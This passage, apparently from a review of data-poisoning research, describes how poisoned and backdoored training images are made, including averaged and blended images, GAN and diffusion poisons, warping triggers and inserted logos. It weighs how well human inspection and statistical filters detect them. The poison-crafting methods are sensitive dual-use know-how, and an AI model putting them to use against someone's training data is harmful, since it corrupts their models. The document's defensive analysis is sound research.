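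The pixel limit measures similarity to a particular base image and is only a rough guide to realism. As with other pixel distances, a slightly shifted photograph counts as very different from the original. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack a clear measure of how much noise can be added before people notice it. Neither paper includes tests with human observers, so the evidence on how the poisons look consists of pixel limits and published examples.

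A program can still detect these natural-looking poisons by comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space.

### Blending codes in a generative model

Generative models offer another way to combine images without adding their pixels. In the attack on unlabelled data, Carlini blended the latent codes of two images and used a GAN to generate images from the blended codes. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, had used a similar method to plant a backdoor.

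Turner and colleagues used a small black-and-white square in the corner of an image as their trigger. Simply adding it to correctly labelled images of planes doesn't work well, because the network can recognise the planes without it and so tends not to learn the square. They therefore made the planes harder to recognise, so that the network would rely on the square.

For this, they trained a GAN on two classes and searched for the latent codes z_1 and z_2 that best reproduced an image from each class. They then generated a new image from

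(1 − τ)z_1 + τz_2

where τ sets how far the image moves from the first class towards the second. The poison keeps the first image's label. At τ = 0 the GAN simply reproduces the first image as well as it can, and at τ = 1 it reproduces the second.

In an example that Turner and colleagues show, a frog gradually turns into a horse, without the double outlines of a pixel blend.

Even at τ = 0, the method's reproductions differed noticeably from the original photographs. Turner and colleagues judged that images usually remained plausible up to τ = 0.2, but in the experiment they plot, the attack worked no better than the plain trigger below 0.2. Higher values made the attack stronger and the labels less believable. They chose 0.2 as a compromise by judging the pictures themselves and did not measure realism.

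Their other method, which adds small calculated changes to a real photograph, worked better. They suspect that the GAN's in-between images have "smoothened-out" features and give the network too little evidence for any other class. During the attack, the trigger must override the strong evidence in a clear photograph of, say, a ship. A network that has seen the trigger only on vague images doesn't learn to rely on it enough to do this. If this explanation is right, averaging latent codes can also remove an image's distinctive features, even though it doesn't produce two sets of outlines.

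### Making detectability part of the objective

A GAN normally consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim. In their system, pGAN, the generator minimises

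αV + (1 − α)W

V is high when the discriminator can tell the poisons from genuine images with the same label. W is the negative of the classifier's loss on a mixture of genuine images and poisons, so the generator lowers W by making the classifier worse. The discriminator and the classifier train in the opposite direction, the discriminator to raise V and the classifier to raise W.

The number α, between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off between avoiding detection and doing damage. At 1, pGAN is an ordinary GAN trained to imitate the genuine images, and at 0 it is trained only to do damage. BetaPoisoning has no comparable term, because its density score does not account for the class whose label the poison carries.

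Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked networks that distinguish the digits 3 and 5, using poisons labelled "5". At α = 0.1, the error rate rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when poisons made up 40% of the training data. The effect was smaller for networks that distinguish sneakers from ankle boots.

At α = 0.3, many digits looked partly like a 3 and partly like a 5, and the shoes resembled high-top sneakers or low-cut boots. pGAN can draw one intermediate stroke where a pixel blend would show two faint ones, so these poisons combine two classes in a single shape. Some real shoes in the dataset are just as hard to classify, so an in-between shoe isn't necessarily suspicious.

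Muñoz-González and colleagues measured one form of detectability, which was how often outlier detectors rejected the poisons. They trained the detectors on trusted images and set them to reject 5% or 10% of genuine digits. For α of 0.1 or more, the detectors rejected a smaller share of the poisons than of genuine digits, probably because the generator produced few unusual digits.

This is good evidence that the poisons pass that filter, but it doesn't measure realism. The detectors calculate the pixel distance to the nearest trusted images, so a blurred average of many fives could pass too. The claim that the poisons look like genuine digits and shoes is based on the published examples.

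### Diffusion models and hybrid objects

Most attacks that start from a real photograph choose it at random. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) generates a more suitable starting image. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise from random pixels in many steps. At each step, the program steers the picture strongly towards the class in the poison's label and weakly towards an image that would help the attack.

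The result becomes the base image for an existing attack, which changes its pixels within a strict limit. The attacker then keeps only the poisons that score best. The program does not average two photographs at any stage.

When Souri and colleagues kept the target fixed and generated base images from different classes, the images still took on colours similar to the target's, but they kept the objects of their own class. Such an image might be a slightly unusual photograph, such as a green frog on a reddish background, but it doesn't contain the outline of a second object.

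Souri and colleagues report a human study as evidence that their poisons aren't mislabelled. The study is stronger evidence than the researchers' own impression, but it tests whether people agree with the labels, not whether the images look realistic. They also describe the images as high quality and support this with examples.

*The Art of Deception*, a conference poster by Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), also combines two classes, using generative AI to merge their visual features into hybrid objects called Chimera Images. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a collection of flower photographs, these images lowered accuracy on one chosen class and left the other classes largely unaffected.

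The poster's abstract gives no measurement to support its claim that the hybrids preserve "appearance fidelity". It also describes their labels as correct, which is debatable because an object halfway between two classes has no obviously correct label. An image of such an object needn't be blurred or ghosted. It could look photorealistic and still puzzle anyone who knows what the real objects look like.

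### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

Shafahi and colleagues' 100% success rate and pGAN's error rate of just over 12% measure different things. The success rate is the share of runs in which the network misclassified one chosen image, while the error rate is the share of all test images that the classifier got wrong. A backdoor's success rate measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen answer across many images.

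Even attacks with the same goal are hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack's original conditions and ran the attack 100 times. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. They then gave the attacks the same task, limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 out of 255 and using a network that had learned its features from a different set of images.

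| Attack | Victim's frozen network is known to the attacker | Victim uses a different network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |

The first two attacks swapped places in the ranking, and none of the three did well against an unfamiliar network. Using the same percentage of poisons doesn't make experiments comparable either. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the percentage at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates varied without a consistent trend.

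The table below compares the attacks by how they make their images. The artefacts for BetaPoisoning are predicted from its formula, while those for feature collision and generative poisons come mainly from published examples. "Two-image blends" refers only to the attacks by Carlini and by Chen and colleagues, because mixup isn't an attack.

| Poison | What is mixed | Pixel constraint | Label | Typical artefact | Attack goal |
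|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaPoisoning | Pixels of many images from one class | Valid range only | A different class | Haze, sometimes saturation | Lower overall accuracy |
| Two-image blends | Pixels of two images | Weights add up to 1, so pixels stay valid | None, or the attacker's choice | Ghosting or a faint pattern | Misclassify one image, or plant a backdoor |
| Feature collision and its polytope variants | Features in the polytope attacks; pixels only if the attacker overlays the target | Penalty or limit on changes to the base image | The base image's own class | Noise or traces of the target; ghosting with an overlay | Misclassify one image |
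| Generative poisons | Latent codes, learned traits of two classes, or nothing | What the model can generate, sometimes with a limit on later changes | Usually plausible, but debatable for hybrids | Imperfect copies, smoothed features or in-between objects | Lower accuracy, misclassify one image, or plant a backdoor |

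## What human inspection can catch

Most judgements so far about how poisoned images look have come from the researchers who made them. A few research groups have instead asked other people to pick out altered images. None of these groups tested BetaPoisoning, but one tested blended images, and its participants caught nearly all of them.

### Spotting altered traffic signs

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced a backdoor trigger that bends an image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker chooses one smooth, random distortion and applies it to every image that should carry the trigger. To test whether people would notice, Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of German traffic signs and made an altered copy of each. Forty people judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. Nguyen and Tran ran the same test on four older triggers, and told the participants beforehand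 how each attack works and what its images look like.

| Trigger | What it does to the image | Altered signs judged genuine | Genuine signs judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Lays a fixed picture over it | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ReFool | Adds a reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| SIG | Adds regular stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Patch | Covers a small area with a pattern | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| WaNet | Bends it | 38.6% | 17.4% |

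Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. For blended signs, the 40 participants gave about 14 wrong answers out of 1,000, so someone who knows what to look for can spot a visible overlay very easily. The result for ReFool is more surprising, because a reflection is the most natural explanation for a photograph that shows two scenes. The reflection hardly made altered signs harder to spot, although participants also mistook more genuine signs for altered ones than with any other older trigger.

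Nguyen and Tran argue that people readily notice content that doesn't belong but often miss small changes of shape. The signs warped by WaNet that participants caught most often included a round sign that wasn't quite round and one with a slightly curved edge. This fits the idea that people detect a blend by its second set of outlines, since WaNet moves the existing outlines and adds none.

The test probably makes blends look easier to catch than they generally are. Each altered sign's original was in the same set of 50, so participants may have been able to compare the two. Nguyen and Tran also chose how strongly to apply the rival triggers. People would surely miss more than 1.4% of the faces into which Chen and colleagues blended their faintest pattern.

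Half of the images in the test were altered, a far larger share than in most poisoned datasets. If 50 of 50,000 images were blended, a reviewer with the same error rates as these participants would flag 49 of the poisons, along with about 5,000 genuine images. A reviewer who expected few poisons would probably flag fewer images but miss more of the poisons.

### A trigger that nobody could find

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on datasets that developers enlarge with AI-generated images. The attack slightly changes the latent code from which a diffusion model makes a picture and leaves the label correct. The researchers told twenty participants what triggers typically look like and asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They drew 200 groups from each of three datasets.

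On average, participants picked the wrong image 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing. Higher resolution didn't noticeably help them. The error rate was 80.78% for tiny CIFAR-10 pictures and 79.45% for much larger photographs of cars.

These participants did no better than guessing, while WaNet's did somewhat better, even though these figures are about twice WaNet's 38.6%. Guessing would produce a different percentage in each test.

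Xiang and colleagues report results only for their own trigger, with no blended images for comparison. This is a weakness because participants who weren't paying attention would also have scored 80%, and a few blended images would have shown whether this group could spot an obvious poison. The result is still plausible because the attack adds no second picture, and Xiang and colleagues point out that generated images already contain odd details that can hide a trigger.

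### Logos that fit the scene

An image can also look wrong when all its parts are sharp. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi et al., 2025) poisons text-to-image models so that their pictures include a company's logo without anyone asking for it. The poisons are ordinary pictures with a logo added in one of two ways.

The simple method is to paste the logo at a random position. In the more elaborate method, a diffusion model lightly redraws the picture several times with an instruction to include the logo. The logo usually appears somewhere plausible, such as the front of a backpack. The program then returns to the original picture and redraws only that area, in the picture's own style.

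Evaluators saw 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time, and decided whether each was suitable for training a model. The researchers had warned them that some pictures might be manipulated, and they could reject a picture for looking manipulated, among other reasons. They easily caught the pasted logos but seldom the fitted ones, even though the same logo appeared in all 25 altered pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse images, flagged pictures with fitted logos almost as rarely as untouched ones.

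A pasted logo is neither blurred nor ghosted, so the obvious explanation for why people notice it is that it doesn't belong where it is. This is the best evidence here that a lack of cohesion can expose a poison whose pixels are otherwise fine. But the comparison doesn't isolate cohesion, because the fitted logos also matched the picture's style and changed its pixels less. Jang and colleagues' signal-to-noise figures imply that, on the larger of the two picture collections, pasting logos caused roughly 2.6 times as much squared pixel error as fitting them.

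The comparison is also biased in favour of the fitted logos, because Jang and colleagues left out pictures, such as snowfields, in which the logo repeatedly looked unrealistic, and favoured busy pictures, where a logo is easier to hide.

GPT-4o could pick out the repeated logo more easily when Jang and colleagues gave it several poisoned pictures at once, and it then kept finding the logo in later pictures. BetaPoisoning's samples share no logo, but they resemble one another, so a person looking at a page of thumbnails might notice them in a similar way.

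### Seeing one picture where there are two

People sometimes fail to notice that an image is a mixture. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, averaged pairs of photographs in equal parts and showed each mixture for a tenth of a second. Three hundred people typed what they had seen. They named an object from only one of the photographs in 70.5% of trials, from both in 6.0%, and nothing in 23.2%.

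The photograph with stronger edges usually dominated the mixed image. Edge strength alone predicted which photograph would dominate in 74.0% of cases, while average brightness did not help predict it. So even when two photographs are mixed at equal weights, the one with weaker edges can disappear.

The experiment by Gruber and colleagues is good evidence that a two-image blend could go unnoticed in a very fast scroll through a dataset, but not of much more. A tenth of a second is long enough to recognise an ordinary photograph, but an inspector would normally take longer. The researchers also asked people to name objects, not to say whether the picture looked wrong, so someone who typed "dog" may well have noticed a strange haze around it.

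Even with more time, people disagree about what a blend contains. Collins and colleagues asked 70 people to look through eleven blends, running from one CIFAR-10 photograph to another, and pick the one that looked like an equal mixture. The average choice was close to the true midpoint. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the answer was off by at least 15 percentage points in at least one version of the task, for example a blend of 65% and 35%.

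In the eight-person follow-up, 38.3% of the probability in participants' answers went to classes that were in neither photograph. The scoring method inflates this figure a little because it spreads some probability over every class a participant hadn't ruled out. Even so, the result suggests that a false label on a mixed image can seem reasonable to someone checking labels.

### How much of this applies to BetaPoisoning

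The blended traffic signs don't represent BetaPoisoning's images well. Each sign image had a foreign picture laid over an intact photograph, whereas a BetaPoisoning mixture should look hazy. Nobody has measured how easily people notice that haze. It might be less conspicuous than a watermark, or it might be more conspicuous because the image has no recognisable object.

The participants in all three inspection studies also knew that some images had been altered, and in two of the studies they knew what to look for. A reviewer who expects only duplicates and broken files would probably catch fewer altered images. Participants in the test by Xiang and colleagues even knew that exactly one image in five was poisoned. That share is high for most attacks, although Cinà and colleagues used the same share in BetaPoisoning's timing experiments.

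Low resolution should hide BetaPoisoning's mixing better in photographs than in digits. A genuine CIFAR-10 frog is only 32 pixels wide and often looks like a soft blob, so a reviewer wouldn't expect much fine detail in a mixture. The haze from mixing would be much easier to notice in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide. Collins and colleagues list low resolution as a limitation of their study because even unmixed photographs can be ambiguous. They found that people were markedly less confident about a blend when both of its originals were hard to classify. MNIST digits are even smaller, at 28×28 pixels, but they are crisp white strokes on black, so a thick, soft ring could stand out.

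### Whether anyone would look

How unrealistic the poisoned samples look matters only if somebody looks at the training images. The main reason to think nobody does is the size of modern datasets. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini argues that unlabelled images get less review than labelled ones because their appeal is that they need little human work. He mentions a classifier trained on a billion images from Instagram. The participants who estimated mixing proportions for Collins and colleagues took a median of 8.4 seconds per image. At that pace, one person would need more than a thousand working years to get through a billion images.

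A few poisons are also hard to notice in a large collection. Chen and colleagues needed only five among about 600,000 photographs for one of their attacks, and they expect that an employee on a company's data team could add that many undetected.

But Carlini also gives the best argument for human inspection, which is that obviously wrong images may be easy to discard. At an assumed one second per image, a person could look through all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in about 14 hours, so an attacker who relies on nobody doing this is taking a risk.

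A reviewer doesn't need to see every image to find poisons. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 poisons with false labels among 50,000 training images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole training set by loss, starting with the images whose labels it gave the lowest probability. The top 300 contained about 20 of the poisons, whereas 300 images picked at random would contain fewer than one on average. The other 80 would still be in the dataset, but a reviewer who had seen the same square in the corner of 20 wrongly labelled images would know to search for it in the rest.

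These arguments are about how much effort inspection takes, and none of these papers measured how often developers look at their training data. The case for inspection seems stronger for BetaPoisoning, because the attack is realistic mainly for small datasets, which take the least time to check. Even at 8.4 seconds per image, a person could inspect all 375 images in one of its CIFAR-10 training sets in less than an hour.

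### When the label gives the poison away

A poisoned image can look real and still be obvious to anyone who reads its label. Turner and colleagues show typical examples from an earlier backdoor attack, in which pictures of other things are labeled "bird". The photographs are unaltered except for a small pattern in the corner, which is less suspicious than the wrong label.

WaNet has the same weakness, despite its success in the inspection test. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the network and then hands it over, so nobody else sees the training images. An attacker who put the bent signs into someone else's dataset would have to give them false labels there too. A reviewer might not notice that a stop sign was slightly bent, but would notice that it was labeled "speed limit". Xiang and colleagues make this point about dirty-label attacks in general. According to the survey *Backdoor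 Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), human inspection is ineffective against attacks that keep labels consistent and hide the trigger.

Checking labels can't find poisons in unlabelled data, and it works only if the reviewer can recognise the class. In the attack on face recognition, every poison carried one person's name, but a reviewer who had never seen that person would have to compare the photographs to find the mismatch. A wrong label doesn't prove an attack, since honest labellers make mistakes, but deleting the image fixes the problem either way.

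BetaPoisoning always uses a false label, which a reviewer should notice much more easily on digits, which stay readable when mixed, than on photographs. A reviewer who can't tell what a mixture of 30 frog photographs shows would have to rely on the haze to reject it.

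## What statistical filters can catch

A program can sort training images by treating each one as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value and measuring the distances between points. It doesn't need a model of how the images look to people. Many filters of this kind are based on the assumption that planted data is unusual, so they discard the points furthest from the rest.

That assumption fails for BetaPoisoning. Its poisons lie close to the average of the class they imitate, as the averaging formula predicts, even though they may look strange. With the CIFAR-10 figures used earlier and pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical photograph is 13.4 from its class average, while an equal mixture of 30 photographs is 2.4 away. A filter that ignored labels and removed the most distant images would have to discard nearly every genuine frog image before it removed any poison.

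A filter can instead flag the poison because it is labeled "ship" but surrounded by frog images, or because it has many near-copies close by.

### Four filters built for BetaPoisoning

Gulciftci and Gursoy based four filters on these traits. The simplest, the proximity filter, ignores labels. It averages each image's distances to its nearest neighbours (by default, the nearest 10% of the dataset) and flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

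Neighbourhood comparison finds the majority label among an image's nearest neighbours and again among twice as many neighbours, and flags the image if the two labels differ. A poison's nearest neighbours should mostly be other poisons with the same false label, while the wider neighbourhood should be mostly genuine images of the imitated class.

The clustering filter works in four steps:

1. It averages all the images labelled as the imitated class.
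2. It measures how far each image with the other label is from that average.
3. It sorts those distances into groups of similar values with k-means, a standard clustering method, and stops adding groups when another one would hardly improve the fit.
4. It flags every image in the group with the smallest distances.

The filter measures distances from the imitated class's average because the poisons carry the other class's label and would distort that class's average. The fourth filter, the distance threshold, uses the same distances but flags every image whose distance is below a fixed limit.

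Gulciftci and Gursoy ran tests on 4s and 6s from MNIST and on planes and ships from CIFAR-10. In these tests, they set the poison share at 20% and averaged five runs. They also ran what they call preliminary experiments on CIFAR-100. In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were poisons, and recall is the share of poisons the filter flagged.

| Filter | MNIST precision / recall | CIFAR-10 precision / recall | CIFAR-100 precision / recall |
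|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.966 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.545 / 1.0 | 0.619 / 0.980 | 0.393 / 0.950 |
| Clustering | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.952 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.983 |
| Distance threshold | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.983 / 0.983 |

Two of the filters made no mistakes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Neighbourhood comparison found nearly all the poisons but also flagged genuine images. On MNIST, it missed no poisons and its overall accuracy was 0.830, so the 17% of the dataset that it misclassified must have been genuine images.

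The CIFAR-100 figures match a single run with 60 poisons and 300 genuine images. In such a run, the proximity filter would have missed two poisons and the clustering filter one. The distance threshold would have missed one poison and flagged one genuine image, while neighbourhood comparison would have missed three poisons and flagged 88 genuine images. If the figures do come from a single run of this size, the small differences between the three good filters mean very little.

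### Where the poisons lie

The best filter settings show roughly where the poisons were. On both main datasets, the proximity filter worked perfectly at thresholds between 3 and 5 but missed poisons at thresholds below 3. This agrees fairly well with the averaging formula, which predicts that two mixtures of 30 CIFAR-10 photographs will be about 3.5 apart. The comparison is loose because the attack code's default number of prototypes may not be 30.

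The distance threshold had to be higher, between 5 and 7, which is a little surprising because poisons scattered evenly around the class average would be closer to it than to one another. The higher threshold suggests that they cluster around a point slightly away from the average. That could happen if the densest part of a class is a blend of its low-contrast pictures, but the thresholds are too rough to confirm this.

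Central poisons may also explain the false alarms of neighbourhood comparison, which Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute to genuine images near the boundary between the classes. Two genuine planes are typically 19 apart, but a genuine plane is only about 13.6 from a mixture of 30 planes. A plane's nearest neighbours may therefore be the poisons, which are all labelled "ship", and the filter would flag the plane because the majority label around it had changed. In Gulciftci and Gursoy's plots, many of the false alarms lie in sparse regions, where an image has no close genuine neighbours to outnumber the poisons.

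If this explanation is right, a simple remedy is to have the filter check the label of the image it is testing, which it currently never does. This would spare the genuine plane, because its label differs from that of its nearest neighbours, while a poison's label matches.

### Conditions that favoured the filters

Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each filter its highest accuracy, which required knowing which images were poisons. A defender doesn't know this, so the perfect scores show that a suitable threshold exists, but a defender might still struggle to find it. It helps that the same ranges worked for digits and photographs. However, they expect the proximity filter to do worse on datasets whose genuine images lie closer together. The digit 1 would be a good test, since most 1s are a single thin stroke.

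The high share of poisons also helped the filter. When poisons make up 20% of a dataset and the proximity filter uses the nearest 10%, all of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons. If only 10 of 500 images were poisons, each would have nine others among its 50 nearest neighbours, and its average distance to those neighbours would rise to about 12, well above the thresholds that worked. A new threshold could still work, because the average for a genuine photograph would be about 18, but the gap would be smaller.

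Neighbourhood comparison depends even more on the share of poisons in the dataset. If a poison's closest neighbours are the other poisons, followed by genuine images of the imitated class, the majority label changes only when the smaller neighbourhood contains between one and two times as many images as there are poisons. At a 20% share, that is 20–40% of the dataset, so the default of 10% would find nothing. A defender would need a good estimate of the number of poisons.

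*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a similar trade-off for backdoors. Using more poisoned samples makes a backdoor harder to remove from the trained network but also easier to detect. Indiscriminate attacks such as BetaPoisoning need a large share of poisoned data to do much damage, so the 20% test is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about smaller shares.

The clustering filter and the distance threshold also require the defender to know which class the poisons imitate. A defender can try both classes when there are only two, but ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of an imitated class and a false label. Trying them all takes little computation, but the clustering filter always flags its lowest group, even when there are no poisons, so it would discard genuine images for every wrong guess. The distance threshold is safer because it doesn't have to flag any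 images.

No one has tested these filters against an attacker who knows about them, and Gulciftci and Gursoy leave that to future work. The filters might still work against such an attacker, because the attack relies on placing poisons in the dense middle of a class, and the filters target the closeness that this makes unavoidable.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that any trigger attack that works leaves a statistical difference between clean and poisoned data. Their test can find this difference in a reasonable amount of computing time. But the test is only guaranteed to do better than guessing, and the proof doesn't cover BetaPoisoning, which uses no trigger.

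### Filters that remove remote images

Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose filters against other attacks. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) test outlier removal against bilevel attacks on linear classifiers. They train a separate detector for each label, using trusted images as in the pGAN experiments. One version measures the distance from a new image to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbour with the same label, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a limit set so that 90%, 95% or 99% of trusted images would pass.

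Statistical filters can catch poisons from bilevel attacks because these attacks tend to push poisons away from genuine data. As a wrongly labelled point moves outwards, a linear classifier's loss on it can grow without limit, and so can the point's influence on training. In a two-dimensional example by Paudice and colleagues, the search for the most damaging point stopped only at the edge of the permitted square.

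On MNIST, poisons making up 20% of the data raised the classifier's error from 3.7% to 39.1%. The fifth-neighbour detector with the 95% limit reduced the error to 7.0%, still almost twice the error without an attack. Label flips did less damage to an undefended classifier but were much harder to detect, because an image with a flipped label is still a real picture and may not be far from other images.

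BetaPoisoning's false label might seem to make its poisons remote, since a mixture of planes has to pass the detector for ships. For photographs, this probably isn't enough. Let V be the squared distance of a typical photograph from its class average, and suppose it is the same for both classes. Two genuine ships then have a squared distance of about 2V. A mixture of k planes has a squared distance from a genuine ship of about

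V + V/k + D²

where D is the distance between the average plane and the average ship. The mixture is closer to the ships than they are to one another unless D² is greater than V(1 − 1/k). With V = 180 and k = 30, D would have to exceed 13.2, which means that the two averages differ by almost a quarter of the full brightness range at a typical pixel. Two soft, hazy averages are unlikely to differ that much.

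An outlier filter that compares a blurred picture of planes only with ships could rate it as more typical than most of them. Digits may be different, because they line up well enough for the average 4 and the average 6 to have distinct shapes. The distance threshold avoids the problem by flagging images that are too close to an average, since very few genuine photographs are.

### Filters that compare labels with neighbours

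*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that compares each image's label with those of its k nearest neighbours in a network's feature space, and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. The features of a feature-collision poison lie among those of the target's class, so its neighbours' labels differ from its own.

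Peri and colleagues tested the filter on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, all of which had succeeded against an undefended network.

| Filter | Poisons removed, of 800 | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Furthest from the class average in feature space | 395 | 1.0% | 50% |
| One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around each class | 168 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
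| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

These poisons included a faint overlay of the target image, so they were partly pixel blends. The best filter used only the disagreement between features and labels, without measuring the overlay. The two outlier filters ignored this disagreement.

The filters did less well in later tests. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Bullseye Polytope withstood both deep k-NN and the class-average filter better than Convex Polytope did. *SAGE*, the 2026 paper on cleaning training data, tests deep k-NN on sets of 500 poisons with strict limits on pixel changes, and the filter found only 19 to 219 of them on average. In one setting, though, removing about 65 poisons was enough to cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 20%. The poisons it caught were probably those closest to the target, which contribute most to the attack.

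Peri and colleagues advise choosing k to be more than twice the number of poisons, so that most of the neighbours are genuine. This advice is especially important against BetaPoisoning. In a training set of 200 frogs, 200 ships and 100 poisons made from frogs but labelled "ship", a filter that compares raw pixels may again find that the poisons are the nearest neighbours of both one another and the genuine frogs. With k = 150, a poison's neighbours are then 99 other poisons and 51 frogs, so the majority label is "ship" and the filter keeps the poison. A genuine frog's neighbours are 100 poisons and 50 frogs, so the filter removes the frog. With k = 250, most of the neighbours in both cases are genuine frogs, so the filter removes the poison and keeps the frog.

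*SAGE* states that deep k-NN offers no advantage once an attacker manipulates the labels. This seems too strong for a few scattered false labels, which are easy to find because they disagree with their neighbours, but it is fair for a hundred false labels clustered together.

### Starting from a few known poisons

The method proposed in *SAGE* needs a person to find two poisons first. It also needs two images from each class that someone has checked and found clean, which makes 20 for CIFAR-10. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into a list of features, and the program gives each unchecked image i the score

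g_i = Σ exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_ij)

Both sums run over the 22 checked images j. The similarity s_ij is 1 when the features of i and j point in the same direction, g_j is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. The program removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. Its score is 0.85, so the program removes it, even though the clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one. If its similarity to the poisons were only 0.6, its score would be 0.21 and the program would keep the image.

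In every CIFAR-10 test against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, the method found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons. After it removed the images it flagged, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of those were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisons.

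Of the four backdoor attacks in the test, the one with a blended trigger kept the highest success rate, 46.2%, down from 93.8%. This may be because the network learned to group images by their content, and a faint overlay barely changes the content.

*SAGE* doesn't test its method on BetaPoisoning, but the method looks likely to work there because the attack's poisons closely resemble one another. With clean-label attacks, finding even two poisons may be difficult. In a test that *SAGE* cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons. BetaPoisoning's strange-looking samples could help a great deal here, since a reviewer who noticed two hazy pictures with implausible labels could have the program search for the rest. The method's weak point is its assumption that the unknown poisons resemble the known ones, and the paper doesn't test an attack designed to violate it.

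### Filtering during training

Some defences watch the classifier learn, as Carlini's did with unlabelled blends. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, train one network as a detector and a second for actual use. The detector trains on the whole dataset for one pass, after which the program measures how uncertain its prediction is for each image with the entropy

e = −Σ p_c ln p_c

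where p_c is the probability it gives to class c. With ten classes, e is 2.30 if the network considers all of them equally likely and about 0.08 if it is 99% sure of one. Backdoor poisons share a trigger, so the network learns them early and soon becomes confident about them while it is still unsure about ordinary images. The program sets aside the confident cases and continues to train the detector on those alone, which widens the gap.

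The filter removed most of the poisons with a blended trigger, but those it missed were enough to keep the attack working. When poisons made up 10% of CIFAR-10, a second network trained on the remaining images still gave the attacker's answer 76.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% without a defence. The success rate fell to 1.4% only when the researchers also mixed parts of the remaining training images with one another. They describe ordinary mixup images as "unnatural", but their defence relied on a form of mixing against the blends that the filter had missed.

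The result shows why recall alone can be a misleading measure of a filter. A backdoor can work with only a few poisons, so a filter that catches 90% of the poisons may achieve little. Missed poisons matter less in indiscriminate attacks because the damage rises gradually with the number of poisons. Gulciftci and Gursoy didn't train a classifier on their filtered data, but a missed poison or two would probably have made little difference.

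### Filters that respond to visual artefacts

Frequency analysis comes closer to directly measuring blur, ghosting or saturation than the filters described so far. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In photographs, the high frequencies are weak because most neighbouring pixels are similar.

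Zeng, Park and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) that images with common backdoor triggers have unusually strong high frequencies. Without using any real attacks, they trained a detector to distinguish clean images from an altered copy of each. To make each copy, they added a block, a shadow or random noise, or faintly overlaid another image from the dataset. They then tested the detector on actual triggers.

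| Dataset | Blended images caught using frequencies | Blended images caught using raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| German traffic signs | 99.43% | 69.91% |
| PubFig (faces) | 100% | 91.80% |

The last figure in the raw-pixel column is less impressive than it looks, because that detector also flagged about two thirds of the clean faces. The frequency detector did much better, but half of its test images were poisons, and false positives are a bigger problem when poisons are rare. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images. At that rate, in a dataset of 50,000 images with 50 blends, it would catch about 48 of the blends but also flag about 1,150 clean images.

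The detector also needed clean data similar to the data under inspection. When Zeng and colleagues applied the detector trained on CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, it still caught 96.18% of the blends but flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further tuning greatly reduced the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 45.67% of the blends. It still caught over 95% of the images with each of the other triggers, so blends were the hardest to detect on new data.

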